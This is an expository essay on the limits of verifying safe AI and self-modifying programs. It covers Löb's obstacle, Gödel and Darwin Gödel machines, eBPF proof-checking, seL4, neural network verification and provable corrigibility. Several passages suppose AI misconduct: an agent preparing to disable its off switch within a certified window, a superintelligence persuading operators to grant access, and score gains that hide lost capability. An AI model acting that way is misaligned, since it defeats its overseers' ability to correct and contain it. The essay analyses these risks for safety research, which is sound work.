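A proof system F can prove "if F proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that F can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a system trusting itself about a statement only "when it already knows the answer". If F could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent F can't prove that everything it proves is true, even if that is the case.

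The difficulty is in showing within F that proofs nobody has found yet can be trusted. Anyone who already has a proof of P in F can use P.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper introduces a model of "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

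Suppose an agent A acts only when it has proved in a formal system F that the action is safe. A considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule and also uses F. A can't work out in advance everything B will do, or it wouldn't need B. It knows only that B won't take an action b without first proving in F that b is safe. So to approve B, A has to prove "if F proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. If F is sound, therefore, A can't approve B on these grounds.

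Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that considers changing only a small part of its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

People who trust F can adopt "whatever F proves is true" as a new axiom and approve B with a short proof. A could do the same if it used this stronger system and B used only F. But B could then approve only successors weaker than itself, and a long enough line of successors would run out of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Another possible response is to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

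The trouble extends beyond theorem-proving systems to logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came from moving from logic to statistical learning. It adds that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, so such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle will stop real AI systems, which don't wait for proofs before they act, but it does little to help anyone who wants a proof of safety.

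### Trusting future beliefs with high probability

A reasoner that works with probabilities can trust itself more. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. If these probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

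Such a reasoner roughly trusts its later beliefs. Even if it currently finds a statement improbable, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95% on the assumption that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely.

Paradoxes are a sensible exception. Let S be the sentence "my future probability for S will be below 50%". If that probability turns out to be 50% or more, S is false. On that condition, the reasoner should, and does, give S a probability of zero now, whatever it will believe later. The theorem allows this by using only approximate information about the future probability, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes as limited-precision access.

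These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. A high probability that each change is safe is also weaker than proof, because the risk accumulates over many changes. If each of 50 changes had an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all 50 were safe would be only about 8%.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning the agents choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They sketch a proof that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The conditions include that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, and that its separate decisions never work against each other, as they might if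 it wrongly expected itself to choose badly later.

On the second condition, Demski and colleagues say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They also say such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. Under a tiling theorem, an agent keeps whatever goals it starts with, so a harmful agent would have just as little reason to change as a safe one.

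### A rule that rewrites programs

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an outside algorithm could determine if a system will stay safe after it next modifies itself. He models self-modification as a rule that takes any program and produces its next version. He requires that the rule be computable and that, if two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function as each other.

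His theorem also assumes that a program that loops forever on every input is unsafe, that the rule keeps it unsafe, and that the rule makes at least one safe program, q, unsafe. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule changes its status (safe or unsafe). His main proof applies Rice's theorem. He also outlines a direct proof. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, it uses a program N that first runs some program p on an input x and then behaves like q. If p halts on x, N is safe and the rule makes it unsafe. Otherwise N loops forever, so it is unsafe and the rule keeps it unsafe. N's status therefore changes exactly when p halts on x.

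The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita infers from it that no algorithm can decide whether a program will stay safe even when we know that it is safe now. This doesn't follow, because if we know that N is safe, we know that p halts, and we can predict that the next version will be unsafe.

In his own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule modifies every program so that it gives an output for at most one input. No program is safe after that change, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" makes no mistakes.

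A different rule does give the result he wants. Programs that only print the description of some program p and an input x are all harmless. The rule turns each one into a program that runs p on x and harms people if p halts. No algorithm can decide for all of these harmless programs whether the next version is harmless. The new version is HaltHarm again, so the difficulty comes from choosing a rule that makes harm depend on an arbitrary computation.

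### Whether a general system has to keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. He considers such a system narrow because he thinks a general AI must be able to modify itself without restriction. On his account, then, no algorithm can certify the lasting safety of a general AI.

Gumbau Mezquita's definition of generality is too demanding. A universal machine is one fixed program that can run every other program. An AI that learns can also be a fixed program if it stores its experience in memory and takes that whole record as its input. Its behaviour may improve for years while the function from records to actions stays the same. By this definition, the AI would be narrow even if it surpassed people at everything. Proving it safe could still be very hard, because the proof would have to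 cover every experience it might have.

The rewrites can also be restricted. For example, an insulin pump could keep rewriting the code that chooses each dose, while a fixed final step limits the dose to a safe maximum. If no rewrite can touch that final step, engineers can prove once that the pump will never exceed the maximum. The theorem doesn't apply, since the pump's rule never turns a program that respects the limit into one that doesn't. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewrites in this way removes the obstacle while reducing the capacity for self-improvement. The size of the reduction depends on the property, because a fixed final step can easily enforce a maximum dose but can't easily enforce "never harms anyone".

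If a self-modifying system starts using a new version of itself before anyone has finished checking it, an unchecked program runs until the check is done. Waiting for the check removes this risk but makes the system slower to change.

Gumbau Mezquita also shows that for any finite set of test inputs, there is a program that behaves correctly on all of them and wrongly elsewhere. An evolving system could therefore pass every test in a growing set, forever, and still misbehave on inputs not yet tested. But he overgeneralises when he says that a checker has to judge a program by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. A checker can also analyse the code, which is how engineers prove things about infinitely many inputs.

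### Supervisors that also rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of AI supervisors, each overseeing the one below it, would not solve the problem. He assumes that every supervisor is a general AI and rewrites itself by a rule that can make a safe program unsafe. His theorem then applies to each supervisor, so adding another creates the same problem one level higher. He thinks this defeats proposals for using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, such as having two of them debate in front of a judge. Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers differs in that it concerns trust in proofs rather than self-modification.

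But a supervisor doesn't have to rewrite itself. A company could freeze the supervisor's program, and then nobody would need to ask whether it will survive its next change. The theorem also covers all the programs a rule might be applied to, so it doesn't show that a particular supervisor's future is unknowable.

A frozen supervisor might fall behind the system it watches, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that a weak supervisor can have blind spots. How quickly this would happen and whether people could replace the supervisor in time are practical questions.

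### Changes that come with a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that changes itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Its initial program has one part that deals with the outside world and another that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the machine's hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, a formula for how well things are going. When the searcher finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than continuing the search, the machine switches. It can replace any of its software this way, including the proof searcher.

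The proof compares switching with continuing to search, so it already accounts for any better change the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements, so the guarantee requires the axioms to be true. If an axiom about the environment is wrong, the machine could make a change that it has proved good but that turns out badly. The proof also concerns only utility, so it protects people only if the utility function gives weight to their safety.

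This guarantee requires the machine to ignore every change that it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, and notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine could never prove that any change is useful. In response to worries about Rice's theorem, he says that a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that it only has to prove which of two options is better, not calculate how good either is. It might easily prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of its proof search is worth the effort. But Löb's theorem could cause trouble even in this example, because finding proofs sooner helps only if the changes they justify are good, and a system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

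Schmidhuber isn't troubled by unprovable improvements, because he thinks people "cannot do much either" without a proof. But people often adopt unproven improvements after trying them out.

### Changes that pass tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. For instance, a new tool may help one language model and confuse another. They therefore replaced proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. This agent studies its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent.

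The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents proved useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to become parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the changes.

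The gains also held with a different language model. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But the system could change only the agent's tools and ways of working, not the language model or the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that changes that raise a test score could introduce vulnerabilities, and that repeated rounds of modification could amplify any misalignment the tests don't measure.

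*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how scores can be misleading even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose an AI can solve all 100 tasks on a test but takes longer than the time limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update raises its score by making it fast enough on one task, but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates its score has risen to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

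A high score is also an imperfect sign that an agent will be good at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a standard of evidence between proof and ordinary testing. When a system tries many changes, some will pass a test by luck. If 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the search for changes from the tests that confirm them, and limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. The stricter the limit, the more real improvements the system misses. The tests also cover only the chosen measure, so they wouldn't detect the broken tasks in the previous example.

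### Limits on proof and limits on growth

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic check that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The same holds if the check makes random choices with a limited chance of error. Keeping the check secret may stop a particular AI from exploiting it, but the check would still be wrong about some programs. A Gödel machine with true axioms avoids bad changes but misses infinitely many good ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine finds changes that nobody could prove to be good, but it may also keep some bad ones.

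None of these theorems prevents a program from rewriting itself into a more capable one. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without proving anything, and evolution also produced human intelligence without proofs. Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that its successor's reasoning is reliable, but that reasoning may still be reliable.

These limits therefore mainly disadvantage careful developers. A company that required a proof of safety for every change would have to give up some good changes and wait for proofs of others, while a competitor that relied on tests could adopt them immediately.

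## What can be certified despite undecidability

A company that wants proof before it runs a program doesn't have to solve the halting problem. The theorems rule out a method that judges every program correctly, but the company can limit which programs it considers, reject some good ones, or control what a program does while it runs.

### Languages in which every program stops

One solution is a programming language without endless loops. Suppose the only kind of loop is "repeat n times", and a program has to settle n before the loop begins. For example:

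1. Set the total to 0.
2. Repeat 12 times: add the monthly payment to the total.
3. Print the total.

Every program in the language stops. The program Q that defeats a halting-checker needs an endless loop, so nobody can write it in this language.

But the language also lacks some useful programs that always stop. One of them is its own interpreter, a program that takes any program p in the language and any input, and outputs what p would output on that input. If the language contained an interpreter, it would also contain a program D that takes a program p, uses the interpreter to run p on p's own text, and adds 1 to the result. If D were run on its own text, it would have to output a number one larger than the number it outputs, which is impossible.

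Linux has a similar restriction for eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could compromise the whole machine. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the kernel therefore has a verifier, which checks that an eBPF program stops on every input and uses memory safely. *eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes an older version that disallowed loops, but newer versions accept loops with a limited number of repetitions.

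### Rejecting what nobody has proved safe

A checker never has to approve a dangerous program if it may reject some safe ones. For instance, a checker could reject every program that contains a delete instruction, including this one:

1. Read a whole number x.
2. If x² = −1, delete all files.

The program is harmless because no whole number has a square of −1. A checker with rules about squares could approve it, but would still have to reject some other harmless program.

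The eBPF verifier also rejects safe programs. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program with room for 800 bytes of data. It first writes u bytes, where u is at most 800, and then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after them. The verifier computes separate ranges for the second write's starting position and length, each from 0 to 800. It calculates from these ranges that the write could reach byte 1,600, so it rejects the program. But the write can't go past byte 800, because a later start lowers the limit on its length.

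This method is only as reliable as the checker. *BeePL* (2025) notes that the eBPF verifier has accepted unsafe programs and rejected safe ones, and that nobody has formally defined what makes an eBPF program safe.

### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed another approach, proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The programmer supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the computer that will run it only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

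*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, applies this idea to programs that the eBPF verifier would otherwise reject. When the verifier can't show that a program is safe, it outputs a condition that would have to hold for something to go wrong. A separate program, called a solver, then searches for a proof that the condition is impossible. The solver has over 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't have to trust it, because a checker of about 5,000 lines examines each proof.

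For the 800-byte program, the condition is that u is between 0 and 800 and the second write ends after byte 800. The proof shows that the write ends at u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest, which contradicts the condition. The proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. In Sun's tests, such proofs got 403 of 512 previously rejected programs accepted. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took about three seconds to check it.

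But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker itself. One of its rules assumed that multiplying two numbers by the same positive number preserves their order. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, but computers store numbers in a limited space. With eight bits, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2. An attacker could use this rule to prove something false, and from that prove anything. Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step proof that the checker accepted as showing any condition to be impossible, whether or not it was.

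Cai and colleagues then built a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the condition is impossible. The two largest parts of the Lean work, which connect Keel's C code to its specification and limit its running time and memory, have more than 65,000 lines. They used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the proofs, but didn't have to trust either tool because Lean checked the result. Keel's users still have to trust other software, including the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the conditions and the compiler that turns the C code into machine code.

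### Blocking an action when a program attempts it

A computer can also enforce a rule without predicting whether a program would break it. Suppose a program does the following:

1. Run an arbitrary program T until it stops.
2. Send 100 emails.

No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will send any emails. But a monitor that counts a program's outgoing emails and blocks any after the 20th can guarantee that it never sends more than 20. Similarly, *Rex* (2025) describes a system that handles the termination of kernel programs at run time instead of trying to prove beforehand that they will terminate.

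A monitor works only if it can recognise the forbidden action and the program cannot bypass it. Stopping a program halfway can also cause trouble. If a program is sending 100 emails to warn staff that a building is unsafe, blocking 80 of them could be worse than letting them all through. A monitor is better at preventing an action than at ensuring that one happens, although it can supply a default answer if a program takes too long.

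### The seL4 kernel

A monitor is itself a program, and engineers can prove that it works. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that keeps programs separate and controls what each can access. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes three main kinds of proof:

- The kernel's C code does what its specification requires.
- The specification lets the kernel protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, one program can't read another's data without permission.
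- The machine code that the compiler produces behaves as the proofs about the C code assume.

The original proof about the C code took 11 person-years and was 200,000 lines long, or about 24 lines of proof for every line of code. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

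The investment has had practical benefits. Carmakers and defence agencies use seL4. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. The failed attempts are weaker evidence than the proofs, but they tested some of the proofs' assumptions.

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. A Rowhammer attack can break this assumption by accessing memory so intensively that the hardware malfunctions. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program gets information from how long another takes. The current proofs cover only systems that use a single processor core.

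A computer running seL4 can run any program within its time and memory limits, so it comes close to the machines in Alfonseca and colleagues' containment proof. But seL4's isolation proofs hold without anyone predicting what those programs will do. If HaltHarm ran on seL4 without permission to access the network or other programs' data, the kernel would block that access whether or not T halts. This isolation prevents only harm that requires such access, and a superintelligence might still persuade its operators to grant that access.

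### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies gatekeepers that decide from a program's code whether to let it run. For a rule like "never do X", evidence can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance. Keeping a secret is even harder to check, because no method can confirm every leak or every case in which the secret is kept.

To show this, Pérez-Acle uses a program that receives a secret bit, 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, it publishes "0". If the bit is 1, it first runs a program T and publishes "0" only if T halts. If T halts, the output is "0" either way and reveals nothing about the bit. If T never halts, the program leaks the secret, because it publishes "0" only when the bit is 0. But observers who see no output can't rule out that T will halt later. Since the program leaks exactly when T never halts, an algorithm that could confirm every leak would also confirm every case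 of non-halting, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general result about rules that concern only a program's visible behavior. Evidence can confirm every case of compliance with such a rule only if a finite record of events is always enough to establish compliance, and an algorithm can list the records that do so. "Never delete a file" fails the first condition because a program that has deleted nothing so far may still delete something later.

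The requirement "On input 0, write a log entry before changing any file" passes the test, because once the program has written the entry, nothing it does later can undo its compliance. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want evidence to settle a requirement to phrase it in terms of something a program visibly does. But a program that has written its log entry could still delete every file. People usually care most about what a program never does, and they need one of the other methods to establish that.

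### A workable gatekeeper

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs it must admit from those it may admit. The gatekeeper needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit other safe programs. If an algorithm can decide whether any program is on the list, the gatekeeper can always reach a decision. If an algorithm can only confirm that a program is on the list, the gatekeeper may never reach a decision on some programs.

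For example, suppose the gatekeeper must admit exactly the two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. It can recognise these programs by reading them, and all of them are safe. But if it must admit every safe program, no suitable list exists. Pérez-Acle regards the eBPF verifier as a gatekeeper with a workable list that leaves out some safe programs. Proof-carrying code provides another workable list, which contains the programs that come with valid proofs.

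The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't help anybody find a suitable list. It is valuable because it shows that a designer has to establish whether the programs people need all fit on some checkable list. Sun's results suggest that better methods can make such a list considerably more useful.

### Models built from proven parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It assumes that people have already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But Melo and colleagues point out that, instead of starting with an arbitrary model, developers can build one from parts that provably have a desired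 property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it.

Certifying a system by certifying its parts works well for halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so a network with a hundred layers does too. The method works less well for other properties, such as keeping data private. One program might read private files without publishing them, while another publishes whatever it receives. Neither leaks private data by itself, but the data leaks if the first program passes the files to the second. Developers therefore need a separate proof about how the parts combine.

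Agents create another difficulty because they run a model repeatedly, so an agent may go on forever even if each run stops. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with time from the agent's reward, so that continuing eventually becomes unattractive. The counter is more reliable, because an agent that responds only to rewards might start another program that isn't penalized, and then stop.

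### Whether halting brings safety

Halting doesn't make a program safe. A program that prints instructions for making a poison may stop within a second, and a computer virus can go on spreading after the program that released it has stopped. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, but they claim that it makes alignment decidable. This is true only if there is a limit on the size of the inputs. Consider a program that takes any whole number n as its input:

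1. Run T on I for n steps.
2. If T has halted by then, print instructions for making a poison. Otherwise, print "hello".

This program stops on every input, but it prints the instructions for some n exactly when T halts on I. So no algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether the program is harmless.

Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example by fixing the input at L bits, which leaves 2ᴸ inputs to check. They accept that this is impractical. An input of 300 bits, or fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

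They therefore also propose running the judge on each output before anyone sees it. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a prepared answer that the judge accepts. This guarantees that the judge approves every answer, even if nobody understands the network that wrote it.

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) argues, by contrast, that nobody can even guarantee that a language model will never advocate violence. Its argument replaces harm with advocacy of violence in the HaltHarm proof, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular system. For example, a system that can only choose among a hundred replies that people have read and approved will never advocate violence.

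A system that answers freely needs a judge that can recognise advocacy of violence. A student might ask for a king's speech before battle from Shakespeare, and people could disagree about whether it counts as advocacy. This disagreement has nothing to do with the halting problem, and solving that problem wouldn't help anyone write the judge.

### The specification problem

Heiser explains that engineers can prove that a specification has particular properties they have defined, but not that it has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. For seL4, they could define confidentiality in terms of which programs may read which data. There is no agreed formal definition of harm in the world, and Pérez-Acle writes that the forbidden operation in his theorems is "not a model of harm".

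Trained neural networks are harder to verify than seL4, whose developers designed the code to be verifiable and knew what each part was for. Developers of a language model adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, which doesn't produce a proof of how it will behave. They can still prove simple facts about it. For example, Melo and colleagues mention a final step that keeps a network's output between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as a probability. This works for any network, but it doesn't make the probability accurate.

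### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless argue that proofs are the only path to controllable AI at or above the human level. Even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible, and people can check a proof without understanding how an AI found it. They could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it is safe, much as the Linux proposal uses a solver that the kernel doesn't trust.

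David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. For an AI that controls the gates of a dam, they might look like this:

- A world model describes how rain and the position of the gates affect the water level.
- A safety specification requires the level to stay below 50 metres.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI keeps the level below 50 metres in every situation the world model allows, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

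The halting problem is no obstacle here, because the operators can reject any AI that comes without a proof. But the guarantee depends on the world model. If it leaves out landslides, the proof doesn't cover one that raises the water. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that people lack models and data complete enough to prove strong claims about AI's effects on the physical world.

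Supporters can reply that testing also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so other people can look for mistakes. This reply seems strong for dams and power grids, where engineers already have good models and clear limits. It is much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to include how they react to advice, and the specification would have to define which reactions are harmful.

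The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple. The programme had planned to choose a dedicated team to develop the AI it needed. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that it dropped the selection shortly before applications closed, after several leading AI models exceeded expectations. Its revised plan includes open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified software and other products.

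AI may therefore greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, which has been the main obstacle to verifying anything much larger than seL4. Keel is an early sign of this, but its specification was unusually clear because computer arithmetic has exact rules. Easier proofs would help most where people can already define what they want, and mistakes in the definition would then matter relatively more.

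### Corrigibility over a limited period

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi tries to specify corrigibility, a narrower property than the absence of harm. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent scores its options separately for deference to people, keeping its off switch available, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and success at its task. Success at the task has the lowest priority and a limited score, so it can't outweigh an order to shut down.

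Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the agent will violate these requirements, even if it has learned the scores with small errors and plans imperfectly. The limit is useful only if developers can tell how large those errors are, including in situations the agent didn't meet in training.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. A reduction from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever stop being corrigible. But a randomised algorithm can certify safety in a reasonable time if the question covers only a fixed number of future steps. For example, if developers simulate 3,000 independent runs of an agent and find no violation, they can be about 95% confident that the agent violates the rules in fewer than one run in 1,000, provided that the simulation is accurate.

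A certificate for an agent's first 1,000 steps doesn't cover step 1,001. Developers could renew it before it expires, but the agent might use those 1,000 steps to prepare something that disables its off switch later. To catch this, the rules would have to forbid such preparations, which would require defining what counts as preparing.

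## Finite computers, time limits and how often hard cases occur

A guarantee for a fixed number of steps is possible because a limited question is easier than an unlimited one. Some people reply to the undecidability arguments that every real computer is limited too. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible states, where a state covers everything it stores, including its place in the program. If the computer is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever.

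Halting is decidable for a computer with finite memory. With m bits of memory there are 2ᵐ states, so a computer that is still running after 2ᵐ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. A checker therefore only has to run it for 2ᵐ steps. Exhaustive checks work well for tiny systems. Pérez-Acle sorted all 2,744 three-state machines of one simple kind without error, and found that 1,850 never perform a forbidden action and 894 do.

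But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. At a billion steps a second, the worst case takes about one second for 30 bits, 13 days for 50 bits and more than 36 years for 60 bits. An ordinary laptop has millions of kilobytes of memory. A single kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Running through them all would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

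There are often quicker ways to tell whether a program will stop. For example, a program that counts to 10²⁰⁰⁰ and then stops fits into a kilobyte, and anyone who reads it can see that it will stop. But this reasoning would work just as well with unlimited memory, so it doesn't depend on the computer being finite. The finite-machine reply is correct that a check is possible in principle, but in the hardest cases that check is still impossible in practice.

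AI systems also receive input. A chatbot can return to an earlier state and then behave differently because the next user types something else. A checker therefore has to determine whether any sequence of inputs could lead to a harmful state. This is still decidable, because the checker could map all the states, with an arrow for each possible input, and look for a path to a harmful one. But for one kilobyte of memory, the map would have 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. If an AI can rent computers over the internet, the checker has to include their memory too.

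### Checking a program within a time limit

A time limit makes the question easier to answer than a memory limit does. If an operator will shut a program down after T steps, the operator only needs to know whether the program does something forbidden within those steps. Running the program in isolation for T steps with the same input will show this. If T is a billion, the run takes about a second.

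One might hope that a clever checker could read the code and reach the right answer much sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program. The proof uses a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite:

1. Suppose a checker always answers correctly whether a program will do something forbidden within T steps.
2. A program can run this checker on its own code. If the checker approves it, the program performs the forbidden action. If the checker rejects it, the program does nothing.
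3. If the checker answered early enough for the program to act within the limit, the answer would be wrong either way.
4. An always-correct checker must therefore spend almost all the available time on this program.

"Almost all" allows for a constant factor, which depends on how efficiently one program can run another. A checker on a computer a thousand times faster would still finish a thousand times sooner. The program can be short even if T is enormous, since a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write down.

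Unlike the halting theorem, this result allows a method that is always correct, which is to run the program. It shows that no always-correct method is much faster than this in the worst case, so a checker that is quick on every program must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. Pérez-Acle demonstrated this with eight checkers and eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven included one that ran programs for half the available time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. Each of the seven was wrong, at every time limit, about the program built to make it fail.

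Pérez-Acle also applies the theorem to computers with m bits of memory by setting the time limit at 2ᵐ steps. But the program in the proof has to run the checker, which may take far more than m bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that checking programs confined to one kilobyte can take 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps. For these programs, Pérez-Acle proves only that an always-correct checker needs nearly as much memory as they do, with the difference allowing for the checker's own code. Whether the check must also be slow depends on how two classes of problems are related. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and P contains those it can solve in a reasonable amount of time. If every problem in PSPACE were also in P, a reasonably quick check would exist. Most computer scientists think this is very unlikely.

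Testing a program under a time limit covers only the input used in the test. A program that reads the date or a website may get different input when it runs for real.

### Verifying neural networks

A neural network that classifies pictures always stops, but its developers may want to know whether a tiny change to a picture could change the classification. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks made of a common type of unit, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

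Each unit either passes its number on or outputs 0. Once we fix which units do which, the network reduces to linear formulas that are easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified several properties of networks of this size that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Their method could rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one. NP-completeness is another worst-case result, and it didn't prevent them from getting useful answers.

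Researchers have since attempted much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between automatic verification tools on networks ranging from about 100 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to 138 million in an image classifier called VGGNet16. Research teams proposed the networks and set the time limits. The tools could attempt networks of these sizes, but they could run out of time on any question. The 18 questions about VGGNet16 had a total time limit of six hours.

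Size is only part of the difficulty. The contest also included two small vision transformers, which classify images using a design related to that of language models. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, so they had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The tools had 100 seconds to show that a classification would stay the same if every colour value in a picture changed by at most 1/255 of its range. A leading language model has many billions of parameters, and people want to know much more about it than whether small changes to its input would alter its output.

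The contest's scoring discouraged guessing. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no conclusion scored 0. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than about a 94% chance of being right. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written with Claude Code over two months, so AI is already helping people build better verifiers.

A correct proof may not exactly match the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. When a network's output is extremely close to the boundary between two answers, rounding can change which one it gives.

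### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and all finite structures

Gumbau Mezquita argues that verification would remain impossible even in a finite world. The argument relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which states that no algorithm can confirm every first-order sentence that is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers connected by cables. First-order sentences are written in a formal language with expressions such as "for every object" and "there is an object".

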